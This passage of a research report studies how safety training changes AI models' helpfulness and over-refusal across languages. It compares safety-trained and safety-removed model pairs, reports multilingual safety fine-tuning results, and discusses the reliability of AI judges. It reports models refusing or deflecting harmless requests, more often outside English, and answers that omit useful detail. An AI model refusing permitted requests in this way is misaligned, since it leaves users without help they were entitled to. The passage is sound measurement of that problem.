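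The marginal cost would be misleading if removing safety behaviour damaged a model more in some languages than in others. Yoon and colleagues tested both versions of each model on P-MMEval, a set of ordinary tasks in many languages. The two versions of Llama scored within about a point of each other in every language. Without safety behaviour, Gemma scored 2.5 points lower in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points lower in other languages, which would make its marginal cost look too small. Qwen2.5 lost 2.5 points in English but at most 1.4 elsewhere, which could explain a little of its extra cost.

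A repeat of the main comparison used 300 ordinary requests that do not look risky. If safety behaviour causes the extra loss of helpfulness, that loss should mostly disappear on these requests. For Qwen2.5, the average extra loss fell from 10.9 points to −0.1, although in Chinese it rose from 5.6 to 7.1. For Gemma, the average fell from 19.3 to 6.2, so about a third of its extra loss also appears on requests with no apparent risk and probably has little to do with caution.

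Answer length accounts for another part of the gap. AI judges tend to prefer longer answers regardless of quality, according to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of how researchers use such judges. Without its safety behaviour, Gemma wrote English answers with a median of 71% of the safety-trained version's length, but its answers in the other languages were about as long as that version's. This probably made the loss of helpfulness look smaller in English and so made the gap look wider. When Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, the marginal cost fell to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

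A win rate also moves towards 50% when answers become more variable, even if nothing else changes. Let d be the safety-trained version's average advantage in quality, and s the spread of quality among each version's answers. If quality follows a bell curve, then

Cost = Φ(−d / (s√2)).

This effect alone could raise Gemma's loss of helpfulness from 17.5% to the non-English average of 36.8% only if s were nearly three times as large as in English. That is unlikely, and a larger s would not explain why Gemma refused more often.

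The judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed fairly well with native speakers. One speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. When the judge and the speaker both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88% to 93% of the time. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the languages in the same order, with slightly smaller gaps between them.

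These checks are weakest in the languages where the judge is most likely to fail. The survey found that researchers often validate AI judges in only a few languages, and that the judges are least consistent in low-resource ones. No native speaker checked the judge in Thai, Arabic or Vietnamese. Yoon and colleagues did translate the Thai answers into English and have them judged again. The average result barely changed, but translation can hide awkward or incorrect Thai.

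### Training the two versions from scratch

A cleaner test is to train two versions of a model from the same starting point and give only one of them safety training. Yoon and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B-Base, which has had pre-training but no training as a chatbot. They trained both versions on the same 60,000 ordinary instructions, balanced across the six main languages. The control also got another 20,000 ordinary instructions in those languages, while the safety-trained version got 20,000 English safety examples instead. In each case, they mixed the two sets and trained on them together.

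The table compares this pair with the released Qwen3-32B, used without reasoning to match the trained pair. It leaves out Korean, where the small trained models often produced broken text.

| Language | Cost, trained Qwen3-8B pair (%) | Cost, released Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 41.5 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 43.8 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| Thai | 39.5 | 45.0 |
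| Non-English average | 41.6 | 47.9 |

Yoon and colleagues treat the agreement between the two columns as evidence that their main method works. English is highest in both columns, but the figures for Chinese differ by 14 points. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Alibaba's own training gave Chinese special attention, which is plausible but untested.

The agreement supports the method only for Qwen3, the family that is an exception to the main result. The trained pair shows that safety training can make a model less helpful in English without making it less helpful in other languages. For Gemma and Qwen2.5, the finding is that safety training can reduce helpfulness more in Thai than in English, and confirming that would require a similar pair trained from one of those models.

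Outside English, the safety-trained version was more helpful than the control, since its score for lost helpfulness was below 50%. The safety training covers over-refusal as well as harmful requests, so it may have taught the model to give better answers to requests that only look risky. The two sets of 20,000 training examples also differ in language and probably in style, so we can't attribute their effects to safety content alone. The language difference should have favoured the control in Thai, where it had more practice, and the safety-trained version in English. The results were the reverse, so the language difference is unlikely to explain them.

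### Over-refusal before and after more safety training

Whether safety training increases over-refusal also depends on the model and the method. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave four chat models additional safety training in up to 44 languages. They built the data from templates, filling each one with dangerous words to make a harmful request and with innocent words to make a harmless request with nearly the same wording. They trained the models first on examples of refusals and helpful answers, then with direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows averages over a separate test in 60 languages.

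| Model | Harmful requests answered, before (%) | After both stages (%) | Harmless requests refused, before (%) | After first stage (%) | After both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |

After safety training, the two Apertus models, which come from a Swiss public research project, answered fewer harmful requests and also refused fewer harmless ones. Safety training therefore doesn't have to make a model refuse more harmless requests, even averaged over many languages. Olmo, however, refused about seven times as many harmless requests as before. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, because human raters agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time.

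Fewer refusals do not guarantee more helpful answers. Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 84.0% to 68.5% after both stages of training. Neuwinger and colleagues think the general instructions mixed into the training may be partly responsible, so the loss may not come from the safety data. They did not measure whether the models' answers to harmless requests became less substantive.

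### Consequences for the four explanations

Safety behaviour produced Gemma's extra refusals in Vietnamese and Thai. Weak language ability cannot directly explain them, because the version without safety behaviour has nearly the same ability in those languages and refused none of the hardest prompts. Misunderstanding could still trigger safety behaviour, for example if Gemma mistook a harmless Vietnamese request for a dangerous one, and the comparison does not show whether this happened.

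The results also fit poorly with the justified-caution view. If Gemma refused because it was likely to give a wrong answer, the other version should have given many wrong answers, and the judge, GPT-5-mini, should have marked it down for them. But on the hardest Vietnamese prompts, the judge rated that version more helpful 54% of the time. The judge may have rewarded confident wrong answers, however, because it had no reference answers and its instructions discouraged giving credit for caution.

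Some of the refusals may also have been justified because the prompts were harmful. When Neuwinger and colleagues had a language model check OR-Bench, it rated around 20% of the prompts as harmful. One of the "harmless" prompts that Yoon and colleagues reproduce is a question about how people made homemade explosives in past conflicts. Llama refused to answer, and the judge counted that as a loss of helpfulness. Such prompts can inflate the measured loss in every language, including English, but they explain a larger loss in Vietnamese only if the Vietnamese translations are more dangerous.

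A lower threshold for refusal fits Qwen2.5's results in Arabic and Thai, where the model refused more harmless requests and gave fewer unsafe answers than in English. It fits Gemma's results less well, because Gemma refused many more harmless requests outside English without clearly becoming safer. Gemma was probably worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in those languages.

The trained Qwen3-8B pair supports the transfer view, because English safety examples changed the model's helpfulness very differently in English and in other languages. It is also some evidence against the idea that models react to alarming words in other languages but fail to apply the exceptions they learned for harmless uses. If that were the main effect, English training should have made the model less helpful in Thai than in English. Poor transfer would also explain Llama's higher rate of unsafe answers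 in Vietnamese and Arabic, though Yoon and colleagues do not know how much safety data Meta used in each language.

These findings may not hold for the least-resourced languages. Yoon and colleagues class Thai and Ukrainian as low-resource, but both are above the usual cutoff of 0.1% of Common Crawl. The method would also work poorly in a language such as Amharic, because if both versions of the model misunderstand most requests, the judge will often call a tie and the score will be close to 50% whatever effect safety training has had. In the African languages that Akinode and colleagues tested, deflections rather than refusals rose on harmless prompts.

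### Closed models

Outside researchers cannot make this comparison for the leading commercial models, because it requires a version without safety behaviour. Yoon and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025, and the results differ so much between them that they are a poor guide to how any other model would behave. A developer could make the comparison itself. Anthropic has a "helpful-only" version of Claude Fable 5.1 with no safeguards, and lets some outside evaluators test its models with and without harmlessness training. Yoon and colleagues point out that even a version like this may have had some safety training.

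Published refusal rates don't measure how helpful a model's answers are. Anthropic's over-refusal figures for Fable 5.1 count only requests the model declined to engage with, so a 0% rate in Korean doesn't rule out Korean answers that leave out half of the useful detail.
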